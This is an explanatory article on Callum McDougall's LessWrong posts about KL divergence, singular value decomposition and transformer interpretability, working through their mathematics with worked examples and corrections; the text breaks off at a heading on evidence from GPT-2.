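# Callum McDougall's explanatory LessWrong posts on the mathematics of machine learning

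## The posts, their author and the ideas they assume

Callum McDougall researches mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's weights and internal activity to learn how it computes its outputs. Between October 2022 and July 2023 he published four posts explaining mathematics used in that research on LessWrong, an online forum widely read by people who work on AI safety. One post explains KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution models another. A second explains singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into simple parts. The other two concern the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

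McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains people for technical work on AI safety. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, as of July 2026, he also reports that he spent about six months on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

The dates come from the forum's archive pages. LessWrong (2022) lists the KL post under 12 October 2022, and LessWrong (2023) lists the post on induction heads under 2 January 2023. The transformer analogy followed on 13 May, according to another LessWrong listing, and the SVD post on 4 July, according to that week's archive page (LessWrong, 2023). The points in the table are karma, the net score from readers' votes, with established members' votes counting for more.

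| Post | Date | Subject | Intended reader | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six (and a half) intuitions for KL divergence* | 12 October 2022 | Several ways to understand one formula | Someone who has met KL divergence and finds its properties confusing | 165 points, 27 comments |
| *Induction heads - illustrated* | 2 January 2023 | How a transformer continues a repeated sequence | Someone who knows how a transformer is built, and some linear algebra | 140 points, 14 comments |
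| *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* | 13 May 2023 | A transformer as a line of people who question one another | Someone who knows the basics of transformers | 89 points |
| *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* | 4 July 2023 | Several ways to understand one decomposition | Someone at home with matrices, especially an interpretability researcher | 71 points, 1 comment |

### How McDougall teaches

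The KL and SVD posts have matching titles and follow the same plan. McDougall opens with a summary, then gives seven short interpretations of the concept (the "half" in the titles comes from splitting one of the six in two). For KL divergence he draws on surprise, hypothesis testing, data compression and gambling, among other things, and for SVD on geometry, regression and images of faces. He warns that the interpretations overlap and invites people to browse. He guesses that more than half the value of the KL post may lie in its summary, and he directs readers of the SVD post to its summary if they are short of time. In the induction heads post, a single finished diagram near the top serves as the summary.

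After presenting the separate interpretations, McDougall looks for what they have in common and ranks them. He thinks data compression may give the most elegant account of KL divergence, but that expected surprise is closer to the real intuition. Without this comparison, a reader could learn seven derivations and not know which one to use.

He is also open about what he finds unclear. One of the interpretations of KL divergence uses Bregman divergence, a way to turn any bowl-shaped function into a measure of difference, and he admits that it is "still not fully illuminating to me". He doubted whether the induction heads post would work on its own. *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* (2023) includes a section on where the analogy fails.

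The two transformer posts have a different structure. In the post on induction heads, McDougall builds one diagram piece by piece, and his own website has a longer version with more of the linear algebra. In the analogy post, he explains each concept twice, first in technical terms and then in terms of the people in the line. McDougall leaves some work for the reader in every post except the one on induction heads. He skips the proof of the best betting strategy in the KL post and a proof about constrained regression in the SVD post. In the analogy post, he asks readers to work out one circuit backwards from the final prediction before looking at his drawing. He puts the hint in a simple letter cipher so that nobody reads it by accident.

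McDougall explains his views on good teaching material most explicitly in *How ARENA course material gets made*, published on 2 July 2024. He starts from something concrete, preferably working code that someone else has written. He then replicates the main results himself, often in one intense weekend, and writes notes to himself on whatever he did not understand at first. Only then does he turn the notebook into exercises. The method rests on the claim that a student working through the exercises is in much the same position as he was during the replication, so he can judge what a student needs by remembering where he had trouble. He turns points where he got stuck into hints, and he includes diagrams he drew to clear up his own confusion.

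Path patching is a technique in which a researcher replaces the activity along one route through a model to see whether that route affects the output. While coding it, McDougall found that it had many variants, some of them complicated, so he made the simplest one the first exercise. He wants each section to state its learning objectives and end on a satisfying result, such as a plot or some text from a language model, because passing an automated test is a dull reward. For topics outside the foundations, he prefers active areas of research that combine theory with coding and need little computing power. He left out causal tracing, an influential method for locating facts inside a model, partly because few people were still working on it and partly because it required careful execution more than new ideas.

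McDougall's preference for active research means that his material becomes outdated. In November 2023 he posted exercises on sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that try to split a model's internal activity into separate meaningful features. By March 2025 his list of posts included an update in which DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for the technique and gave it lower priority. His teaching has since widened. On 27 February 2026 he announced eight new ARENA exercise sets in a post whose title includes both interpretability and alignment science, the experimental study of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. The mathematics in the four older posts has aged much less because it does not depend on which technique is in favour.

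### Probability and logarithms

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose tomorrow brings sun, cloud or rain with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If an ice cream stall sells 100 cones in sun, 50 under cloud and 10 in rain, its expected sales are

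0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 67.

An owner who wrongly believed the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would get 40 from the same sales figures. The result therefore depends on whose probabilities are used as weights. KL divergence involves two distributions, P for the truth and Q for a model of it, and its average is weighted by P alone.

The logarithm of a number is the power that turns a fixed base into that number. In base 2 the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Powers add when numbers multiply: 4 × 8 = 32, and the three logarithms are 2, 3 and 5. This is useful in probability because the chances of independent events multiply. Three heads in a row from a fair coin have probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, while in base-2 logarithms the same calculation is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Sums are easier to average and to differentiate than products, and they stay at a manageable size. Any particular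 sequence of 2,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰², too small for a computer's standard number format, but its natural logarithm is an unremarkable −1,386. (Natural logarithms, written ln, use the base e, about 2.718. A change of base only multiplies every logarithm by the same constant.)

Logarithms also suit anything that grows by multiplication, such as a gambler's money. For example, a bet might double the stake or cut it to 0.4 of its size, with equal chances. The expected multiplier is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, so the bet gains money on average. But the expected logarithm is (0.693 − 0.916)/2, or about −0.11, so a gambler who stakes everything each time will, over a long run, almost certainly lose about a tenth of the money per round. McDougall relies on this when he measures a bettor's success by expected log winnings.

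### Vectors and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) goes three steps across and four up, and has length 5. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product is how far the other extends in its direction, so (3, 4) has a component of 3 along (1, 0).

Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their dot product is zero. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Adding any amount of one direction to a vector doesn't change the vector's component along the other, so a vector can store a separate piece of information along each.

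A matrix is a grid of numbers, but McDougall prefers to treat it as a map that takes one vector in and gives another out. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) sends (x, y) to

(x + 2y, 3x + 6y) = (x + 2y) × (1, 3).

Every output is a multiple of (1, 3), and which multiple depends only on the input's component along (1, 2). The matrix maps any input orthogonal to (1, 2) to zero, so an input such as (2, −1) becomes (0, 0) and can't be recovered from the output.

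A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions among its possible outputs, so this matrix has rank 1. A shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) has rank 2 and loses no information, since the second output is y and subtracting it from the first gives x. SVD writes a matrix of any rank as a sum of rank-1 matrices like the first example, whose input directions are mutually orthogonal, as are their output directions.

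### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and in many models it adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that the transformer's layers read from and add to. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often study, this vector has 768 entries. In a made-up example with only three entries, the first marks a name, the second marks a pronoun, and the third starts at zero. The vectors for the text "Ann said she" are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

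An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and two matrices describe what it does. The QK matrix sets where the head attends. It combines the vector at the receiving position with the vector at each position up to and including that one, and gives a score for each pair. Suppose the QK matrix in the example gives a score of 4 when a pronoun looks back at a name, and 0 otherwise. From "she", the scores for "Ann", "said" and "she" itself are 4, 0 and 0. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here the weights are about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. (Real heads also divide the scores by a constant first.)

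The OV matrix determines what the head moves. In this example, it reads the first entry of the vector at the source and writes the result into the third entry at the destination. Only "Ann" has a nonzero first entry, so the head adds 0.965 × (0, 0, 1) to the vector at "she", which becomes (0, 1, 0.965). That vector now records that a name came earlier. At "said", both available scores are 0, so the head splits its attention evenly between "Ann" and "said" and adds 0.5 to the third entry. At "Ann", the head can attend only to "Ann", so it adds 1.

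Both matrices in this example have rank 1. In a real model the rank is higher but still small for the size of the matrix. Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768, so the head's QK and OV matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64. McDougall gives this as a main reason for interpretability researchers to care about SVD, which identifies the few directions that such a matrix uses.

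The layers of attention heads alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each with an input direction and an output direction. The neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input direction, usually adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output direction by the function's output and adds the result to the stream.

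In the example, a neuron with input direction (0, 1, 1) and a constant of −1.5 computes 1 + 0.965 − 1.5 = 0.465 at "she", so it is active. At "Ann" it computes 1 − 1.5 and at "said" 0.5 − 1.5, both negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The neuron responds only to a pronoun that follows a name, a combination that no purely linear map could pick out in this way. Later heads and neurons can use its output, and interpretability researchers call this chaining of simple steps composition. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

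After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into a probability distribution over the next token. In the KL post's notation, this distribution is Q, a model of how text continues. Training adjusts the weights so that Q gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

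## KL divergence: six and a half readings of one formula

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much worse Q is than P at predicting outcomes that come from P. *Six (and a half) intuitions for KL divergence* (McDougall, 2022) explains this measure in seven ways, which are easiest to compare on a single example. A footnote in the post uses P = (0.1, 0.9) and Q = (0.01, 0.99). Suppose these describe a train that is late on 10% of days and a passenger who believes it is late on only 1%.

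### Extra surprise

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability someone assigned to it. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. McDougall motivates the definition by requiring that events sure to happen carry no surprise, that less likely events carry more, and that the surprises of independent events add up. The negative logarithm is the only function that meets all three requirements, apart from a choice of unit.

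The entropy of P, written H(P), is the average surprisal for someone who knows P. The cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the same outcomes for someone who believes Q. KL divergence is the second minus the first:

D(P||Q) = Σ p(x) × (ln p(x) − ln q(x)) = cross-entropy − H(P).

| Nats | Late | On time | Average under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under Q | 4.6052 | 0.0101 | 0.4696 |
| Surprisal under P | 2.3026 | 0.1054 | 0.3251 |
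| Difference | 2.3026 | −0.0953 | 0.1445 |

On most days the passenger is slightly less surprised than someone who knows the true rate. On late days the passenger is more surprised, by enough that the average extra surprise is 0.144 nats a day.

The average can never be negative. Since ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, −D(P||Q) = Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is zero when both distributions sum to 1. So no set of beliefs Q does better on average than the true probabilities P, and only Q = P does equally well.

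### Evidence and likelihood

The bottom row of the table also shows how strongly each outcome favours P over Q. A late train is ten times as probable under P as under Q, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the log odds in favour of P. A punctual train subtracts 0.095. If P is true, the log odds rise by 0.144 nats a day on average, and someone who starts with even odds needs about 32 days to reach 100 to 1.

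Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. For N independent outcomes, the average log-likelihood is the mean of ln q(x) over the data. As N grows, this approaches

Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −cross-entropy = −H(P) − D(P||Q).

The parameters affect only Q, so H(P) is constant, and the parameters that minimize the cross-entropy also minimize the divergence. They also maximize the likelihood. If the train is late on 10 days out of 100, the log-likelihood is −32.5 under P and −47.0 under Q, so the record is about 1.9 million times as probable under P.

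McDougall reaches the right conclusion but makes a mistake in the argument. He calls Σ p ln q the cross-entropy, leaving out the minus sign, and then writes that minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising the divergence, when it is equivalent to minimising the divergence. Two readers pointed this out in the comments, but the post still contains the sentence.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) gets the sign right. Shlens uses the probability of a tally of outcomes instead of the probability of one particular sequence. Many sequences produce the same tally, and counting them cancels the entropy term, so the average log-likelihood tends to exactly −D(P||Q). Shlens bases his whole explanation on likelihood and calls the data-compression reading "bereft of intuition". McDougall's preference is almost the opposite, and he warns that the likelihood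 reading may not enlighten everyone.

### Wasted code length

A good code gives short strings to common outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, its surprisal. The passenger's code would use 6.64 bits for "late" and about 0.014 for "on time", an average of 0.677 bits a day. A code designed for P would average 0.469, so the passenger's code uses an extra 0.208 bits (0.144 nats) a day.

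A single message can't be 0.014 bits long, but a code can approach these averages by encoding long runs of days as single messages. Over 1,000 days the totals would be about 677 and 469 bits. McDougall says that the ideal lengths apply only in a limit. For three events with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, he suggests the strings 0, 10 and 11, which average 1.2 bits per event, compared with an entropy of 0.92 bits.

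### Winning against a bookmaker

Now suppose a bookmaker believes Q and takes no cut. A fair payout at those probabilities is 1/q for each unit staked, so the bookmaker pays 100 on a late train and 1.01 on a punctual one. A bettor who knows P divides all their money between the two outcomes in fractions C. Their expected log winnings are

Σ p ln(c/q) = D(P||Q) − D(P||C).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when C equals P. The bettor should therefore put 10% on "late" and 90% on "on time", which solves the exercise that McDougall leaves to the reader. A late train then multiplies the money by 10, and an on-time train multiplies it by 0.909. The logarithms of these factors, 2.303 and −0.095, match the bottom row of the table. Over a long run, the money grows by about 15.5% a day.

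Kelly made this argument in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), where he remarked that such a gambler ignores the posted odds. The argument assumes that the gambler wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. A unit staked on "late" returns 10 on average, while a unit staked on "on time" returns 0.91, so someone who wanted the most expected money would stake everything on "late" every day. Their expected wealth would grow tenfold daily, but their chance of having any money left after ten days would be one in ten billion.

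Kelly described a gambler for whom this is still the right policy. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so logarithms have no special role, and he should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return. D(P||Q) is therefore a growth rate for someone who reinvests, and McDougall's phrase "expected winnings" is correct only on a logarithmic scale.

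### Buying every lottery ticket

The "half" reading replaces the bookmaker with a lottery in which the holders of the winning number share all the ticket money. If Q is the share of tickets on each number, the players' purchases set the odds, and the earlier result still holds. McDougall also considers a lottery in which every number is equally likely to win and the number of tickets on each follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random choices. He writes that someone who buys one of every ticket can expect a profit of D(U||Q), where U is uniform and Q is Poisson.

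This fails as written. U is a distribution over lottery numbers, while a Poisson distribution describes how many people chose a number, so the two are defined over different outcomes. If Q is instead the rivals' share of tickets on each number, the outcomes match, but the divergence is infinite. With one rival ticket per number on average, about 37% of the numbers have no rival ticket, so Q is zero there and U is not. The actual profit is finite, since the buyer can win at most the whole pot, which is twice what they paid.

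The claim works if Q includes the buyer's own tickets. When k rivals hold the winning number, the buyer gets back 2/(1 + k) times the stake. The average of ln(2/(1 + k)) over the Poisson distribution is about 0.12 nats, which equals D(U||Q) for the corrected Q. At that rate, the money of a buyer who reinvests grows by about 13% per draw.

Expected money is another distinct quantity. Moffitt and Ziemba (2018), in *A Method for Winning at Lotteries*, analysed the same set-up with 1,000 numbers and 1,000 rival tickets and found an expected return of 26.41%. They also showed that someone who buys only some of the numbers loses money on average unless they hold at least 583. Below that, the chance that nobody wins and the pot carries over to the next draw is too high.

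McDougall cites Canada's 6/49 Lotto as a real lottery where buying every ticket could in theory be profitable, but lists the organisers' cut, ticket limits and the expense as obstacles. In *Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?*, Moffitt and Ziemba (2018) put the cost at about $42 million, for 13,983,816 combinations at $3 each. The organisers keep 60% of the money staked. In one scenario, where the other players bet $30 million, the buyer breaks even only if earlier draws have left almost $37 million in the jackpot. The profit in that scenario comes mostly from the leftover money, with very little from the uneven spread of tickets that the divergence measures.

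### The gap above a tangent

To find the Bregman divergence of x from y for a convex (bowl-shaped) function φ, draw the tangent to φ at y, extend it to x, and measure how far φ(x) lies above it:

D_φ(x||y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y) × (x − y).

For φ(x) = x², the tangent at x = 3 has height 21 at x = 5, where the curve has height 25. The gap is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 5. With several variables, the slope becomes a list of slopes and the last product becomes a dot product.

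Entropy is concave, so its negative, Σ p ln p, is convex. Its slope in each direction at Q is 1 + ln q. Substituting gives

Σ p ln p − Σ q ln q − Σ (1 + ln q)(p − q) = Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q = D(P||Q),

because the remaining terms, Σ q and −Σ p, cancel. The tangent has a simple meaning. Its height at P is Σ p ln q, minus the cross-entropy. For the passenger, the tangent drawn at a 1% chance of lateness has a height of −0.470 above the 10% mark, and the curve has a height of −0.325. The gap is the same extra surprise as before.

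McDougall's analogy with ordinary distance needs a correction. He compares negative entropy to the squared length of a vector and takes the "zero" of the analogy to be a distribution in which one outcome is certain. But squared length is smallest at zero, while negative entropy is largest when one outcome is certain and smallest at the uniform distribution, U. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) note in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the entropy of a distribution P over n outcomes is ln n − D(P||U). Negative entropy is therefore the divergence from U minus a constant. Adding a constant to the function that generates a Bregman divergence doesn't change the divergence, so the analogy works with U as the zero point.

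### Why the order matters

McDougall thinks most of the readings share a theme, which is that D(P||Q) measures how much P and Q differ in the world where P is true, and that this is why it is not symmetric. In a footnote he illustrates this with the numbers behind the train example, but he overstates the case by calling D(P||Q) "very large". If the passenger is right and the 10% figure is wrong, the relevant quantity is D(Q||P), which is 0.071 nats, about half of D(P||Q).

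The contrast is larger when beliefs are more extreme. If the passenger puts the chance of a late train at one in a million, D(P||Q) rises to 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, because the passenger is then ruling out an event that happens a tenth of the time. D(Q||P) never exceeds −ln 0.9, about 0.105 nats, which is the divergence when a tenth of the probability is reserved for an event that never happens.

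In April 2026 a reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, rejected McDougall's explanation. The reader argued that the difference between two distributions should be the same whichever of them is true, and gave the example of two coins with probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.6. Someone replied that the divergence for this pair is symmetric. It is 0.081 nats in both directions, because exchanging heads and tails turns one coin into the other. The critic answered that the argument applied equally to 0.5 and 0.99. For that pair, the divergence is 1.61 nats when the fair coin is P and 0.64 when it is Q.

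The critic is right that the word "difference" suggests something symmetric, and "cost" is better. Someone who expects heads 99% of the time incurs a large penalty if the coin is fair, because half the tosses are tails. Someone who believes a 99% coin is fair incurs a moderate penalty on almost every toss and never a large one. The two penalties need not be equal overall.

The same critic also asked what a "true" distribution could mean when P and Q are two people's beliefs, such as when one person gives a probability of 0.4 that Mars once had life and another gives 0.6. Other readers replied that the formula doesn't require a true distribution, only an average weighted by P, whoever holds P. On this view, D(P||Q) is how much more surprised a person with beliefs P expects a person with beliefs Q to be, on average. Since the divergence is never negative, each expects the other to do worse.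 In the coin example, the person who believes 0.5 expects the other's extra surprise to be 1.61 nats, and the person who believes 0.99 expects 0.64.

The reply succeeds, and it makes McDougall's theme more general. The asymmetry comes from averaging over P, and the most common reason to do that, though not the only one, is that P is the true distribution. *Why is Kullback-Leibler divergence not a distance?* (2017) lists another interpretation, information gain, in which both distributions can be one person's beliefs. If a forecast raises someone's probability of rain from 50% to 90%, the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.368 nats.

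A LessWrong reader offered a more visual example, which McDougall liked. One distribution has two peaks, and another has a single peak that coincides with one of them. The two-peaked distribution is a tolerable model of the single-peaked one, but the single-peaked distribution is a terrible model of the two-peaked one because it misses a whole class of events. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if P is Q restricted to some event, D(P||Q) is minus the logarithm of the event's probability under Q. If Q has two equal, separate peaks and P keeps only one, D(P||Q) is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while D(Q||P) is infinite.

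The choice of direction matters in machine learning. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model. As a Hacker News reader noted, this penalty usually has the trained model's distribution in the first position. The penalty is high for text that is very unlikely under the reference model, but it does little to stop the trained model from dropping some kinds of text altogether. Dropping half of what the reference model would write adds only 0.69 nats to the divergence.

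### A resemblance to squared distance

Several commenters on LessWrong thought the post had missed an important intuition, that KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance than a distance. For two coins close to fair, halving the gap between their probabilities of heads cuts the divergence to about a quarter, from 0.081 nats for 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.020 nats for 0.45 and 0.55.

One commenter cited Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, who proved a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Take a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and a distribution R outside it. Let Q be the member that minimises D(Q||R). Then every member P satisfies

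D(P||R) ≥ D(P||Q) + D(Q||R).

With finitely many outcomes, the two sides are equal if the set contains every distribution with certain fixed averages or probabilities. For example, let R give three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, and consider all distributions that give the first outcome 1/2. The closest to R is Q = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), with D(Q||R) = 0.059. Another member is P = (1/2, 1/2, 0), with D(P||Q) = 0.347. D(P||R) is 0.405, which equals D(P||Q) + D(Q||R) up to rounding.

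*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) contains a counterpart for model fitting, where the first distribution is the data and stays fixed, while the second is the model and varies. Exponential families are a broad class of models that includes bell curves. If a member of the family matches the data on certain averages (for bell curves, the mean and variance), it is the unique closest member to the data. The divergence from the data to any other member equals the divergence from the data to this best fit plus the divergence from the best fit to that member.

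Pinsker's inequality, which the commenters also mentioned, relates the divergence to a more familiar distance V, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. D(P||Q) is at least V²/2. For the coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, V is 0.4 and the bound is 0.080, just below the actual divergence of 0.081. For the train, V is 0.18 and the bound is 0.016, far below the actual 0.144, because V doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is.

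Csiszár stressed, however, that the divergence is not a metric (the mathematical term for a proper distance), and van Erven and Harremoës add that it isn't the square of a metric either.

### Readers and a republished version

LessWrong readers liked the post. One praised its "mostly succinct pedagogy of timeless essentials" and recommended it as a reference, but asked for tighter and less self-conscious prose. Another wanted example pairs of distributions, with an explanation of why each divergence is large or small and why it changes when the two distributions are swapped. The post has little of this outside its footnote. A third reader made an animation of the casino game.

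One reader asked whether mutual information, a measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, could help to explain KL divergence. McDougall thought it made more sense to use KL divergence to explain mutual information. Mutual information is the KL divergence when P is the true joint distribution of the variables and Q is a model that treats them as independent, so it measures how much information is lost by ignoring their connection.

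On 9 April 2026 Carlo Nicolini published a lightly edited version on his website, crediting McDougall. Nicolini's version correctly states that minimising cross-entropy minimises the divergence, but it keeps the earlier sentence that leaves out the minus sign. It also introduces an error in the section on expected surprise, where Nicolini writes the divergence as the average surprisal under P minus the average surprisal under Q. For the late train, that would give −0.144 nats.

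## Singular value decomposition: a matrix as input and output directions

The SVD of a matrix M is a sum of rank-1 parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the dot product of the input with a direction v, multiplies it by a factor σ, and outputs that amount of another direction u. The v's are mutually orthogonal, as are the u's, and all have length 1. The factors are the singular values, which are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest.

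Textbooks call the v's and u's right and left singular vectors. McDougall calls them input and output directions in *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, where he describes the sum above as the most natural way to think about SVD. He also uses the more common form M = USVᵀ, which stores the directions as the columns of U and V. (One passage in the post says that the output directions are the rows of U, but a later one correctly says columns.)

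McDougall illustrates the idea with a shear. The one described earlier, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), has two parts:

| | Input direction | Singular value | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | (0.526, 0.851) | 1.618 | (0.851, 0.526) |
| Second part | (0.851, −0.526) | 0.618 | (0.526, −0.851) |

The input (1, 0) has a component of 0.526 along the first input direction and 0.851 along the second. The first part outputs 0.526 × 1.618 × (0.851, 0.526) = (0.724, 0.447), and the second outputs (0.276, −0.447). They add up to (1, 0), which is where the shear sends this vector.

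Each part resembles an MLP neuron without the nonlinear function. McDougall also notes that, unlike the singular directions, the neurons' directions can't all be orthogonal, because an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. McDougall thinks these differences help explain why the singular directions of a transformer's weights might be interpretable. Orthogonality keeps the parts from interfering with one another, but every matrix has an SVD, even one filled with random numbers, so only experiments can show whether the directions mean anything.

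### Stretching and approximation

The geometric reading breaks the shear into three steps. Rotate the plane clockwise by 58.3°, which brings the first input direction onto the horizontal axis. Multiply horizontal distances by 1.618 and vertical ones by 0.618. Then rotate anticlockwise by 31.7°. The result is the same as the shear's, and each step is easier to picture. (Some matrices also need a reflection.)

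Dropping the smaller parts of the sum gives an approximation of lower rank. The first part of the shear is the matrix with rows (0.724, 1.171) and (0.447, 0.724). The squared Frobenius norm measures a matrix's size as the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. For the shear this is 3, and the first part accounts for 2.618 of it, or 87%, leaving a squared error of 0.382. Keeping the top row and replacing the bottom one with zeros also gives a rank-1 approximation, but with a squared error of 1.

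By the Eckart-Young theorem, no matrix of the same rank approximates M more closely than the truncated SVD, whether the error is measured in the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. The proof for the spectral norm is short. Any rank-1 matrix sends some unit vector to zero, but the shear stretches every unit vector by at least 0.618, so the two matrices differ by at least that much on that vector. In general, a matrix of rank k sends some nonzero combination of M's first k + 1 input directions to zero, and M stretches every such combination by at least its (k + 1)th singular value.

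McDougall concludes that the largest singular values account for most of what a matrix does. This is true on average over inputs from all directions, but a network's inputs may favour some directions over others. For example, the rank-1 approximation of the shear outputs zero for the input (0.851, −0.526), although the shear itself does not.

### Solving equations and recovering inputs

Least squares regression finds the x that makes Mx as close as possible to a target b. SVD splits this into separate problems, one for each pair of input and output directions. Dividing the component of b along an output direction by the singular value gives the amount of the matching input direction in x. For b = (1, 1), the components are 1.376 and −0.325. Dividing gives 0.851 and −0.526, and combining the two input directions in those amounts gives x = (0, 1), which the shear sends to (1, 1).

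A limit on the length of x changes the answer. McDougall skips the proof but suggests using a Lagrangian, which here means adding λ|x|² to the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero multiplies the earlier answer's component along each input direction by σ²/(σ² + λ). If x can be at most 0.632 long, λ is 1, and the solution keeps 72% of the first component and 28% of the second, which gives x = (0.2, 0.6). The solution keeps more of the components along directions with large singular values because each unit of length along those directions changes the output more.

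Division by the singular values also determines how accurately the input can be recovered from the output. If a measurement of the shear's output is wrong by 0.1 along the first output direction, the recovered input is wrong by 0.062, while the same error along the second direction makes it wrong by 0.162. The error in the recovered input grows as the singular value shrinks, and when the singular value is zero, the input along that direction can't be recovered. The earlier rank-1 matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), has singular values 7.07 and 0, so it loses one input direction. McDougall plots the singular values of a 1,024 by 768 matrix from GPT-2 small. Its rank is technically 768, but the values become small long before the last one.

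### Data and faces

SVD can also describe a table of data. For example, the four points (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, −1) are the rows of the shear and their negatives. A table with these points as rows has the same input directions as the shear. Each column averages zero, as principal component analysis requires, and in that method the input directions are called components. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and here it accounts for 87% of the variance.

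McDougall shows that the data's scores along different components have zero covariance, then says that they vary independently, which doesn't follow. These four points are a counterexample. Their pairs of scores are (1.376, 0.325), (0.851, −0.526) and the negatives of both. The products of the paired scores average zero, but if the first score is 1.376, the second must be 0.325. Zero covariance rules out a linear trend, but it implies independence only in special cases such as jointly normal data.

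For images, McDougall flattens each picture into a column of pixel values and puts the columns side by side. When the pictures are faces, the output directions look like ghostly faces, and researchers call them eigenfaces. The first few in his example capture broad shading, and later ones show lips, eyes and shadows in more detail. A sender can compress a face into its dot products with the first k eigenfaces, and the receiver rebuilds it by multiplying each eigenface by its dot product and adding the results.

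By the Eckart-Young theorem, no other set of k patterns gives a smaller total squared error on the same dataset. McDougall compares this method with the Fourier transform, which builds every image from the same fixed waves. The receiver already knows those waves but needs a copy of the eigenfaces. For 1,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, 50 eigenfaces and all the dot products take about 255,000 numbers, 6% of the original 4.1 million. For a single image, the eigenfaces alone would take 50 times as many numbers as the image.

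### Proving that every matrix has an SVD

Every symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal directions that it only rescales. This is the spectral theorem, and many proofs of the singular value decomposition of a matrix M apply it to MᵀM. McDougall calls that "massive overkill" and gives a proof that needs only basic calculus.

The first input direction, v₁, is the unit vector that M stretches most. The stretch factor is σ₁, and the direction of the output is u₁. Each later input direction is the unit vector that M stretches most among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The shear leaves the length of a unit vector at 0° unchanged and stretches one at 45° to 1.581 and one at 90° to 1.414. The maximum length is 1.618, at 58.3°, which is the first input direction in the table.

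The v's are orthogonal because the procedure requires it, but we have to prove that the u's are too. Turning v₁ by a small angle θ towards v₂ changes the squared length of the output by about 2θ(Mv₁ · Mv₂). If Mv₁ and Mv₂ were not orthogonal, a small turn in one direction or the other would make the output longer, which is impossible because v₁ already gives the longest output. The same reasoning works for every later pair.

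McDougall likes this proof because it gets to the essence of SVD. It introduces each singular value as a stretch factor and shows that the spectral norm equals the largest singular value without a separate proof.

McDougall's last step contains a mistake. The procedure stops when M sends every remaining vector to zero, and he says that the chosen v's must by then span the whole input space. That is true only if M sends no nonzero vector to zero. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), the procedure stops after one direction, although the input space has two dimensions. Adding any orthogonal directions that complete the set, each with a singular value of zero, repairs the proof. M and the sum of its parts then agree on a complete set of directions, so they are the same matrix. Hänni's *Singular Value Decomposition* (2023) states the theorem in this fuller form and includes an example with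 a singular value of zero.

### Evidence from GPT-2

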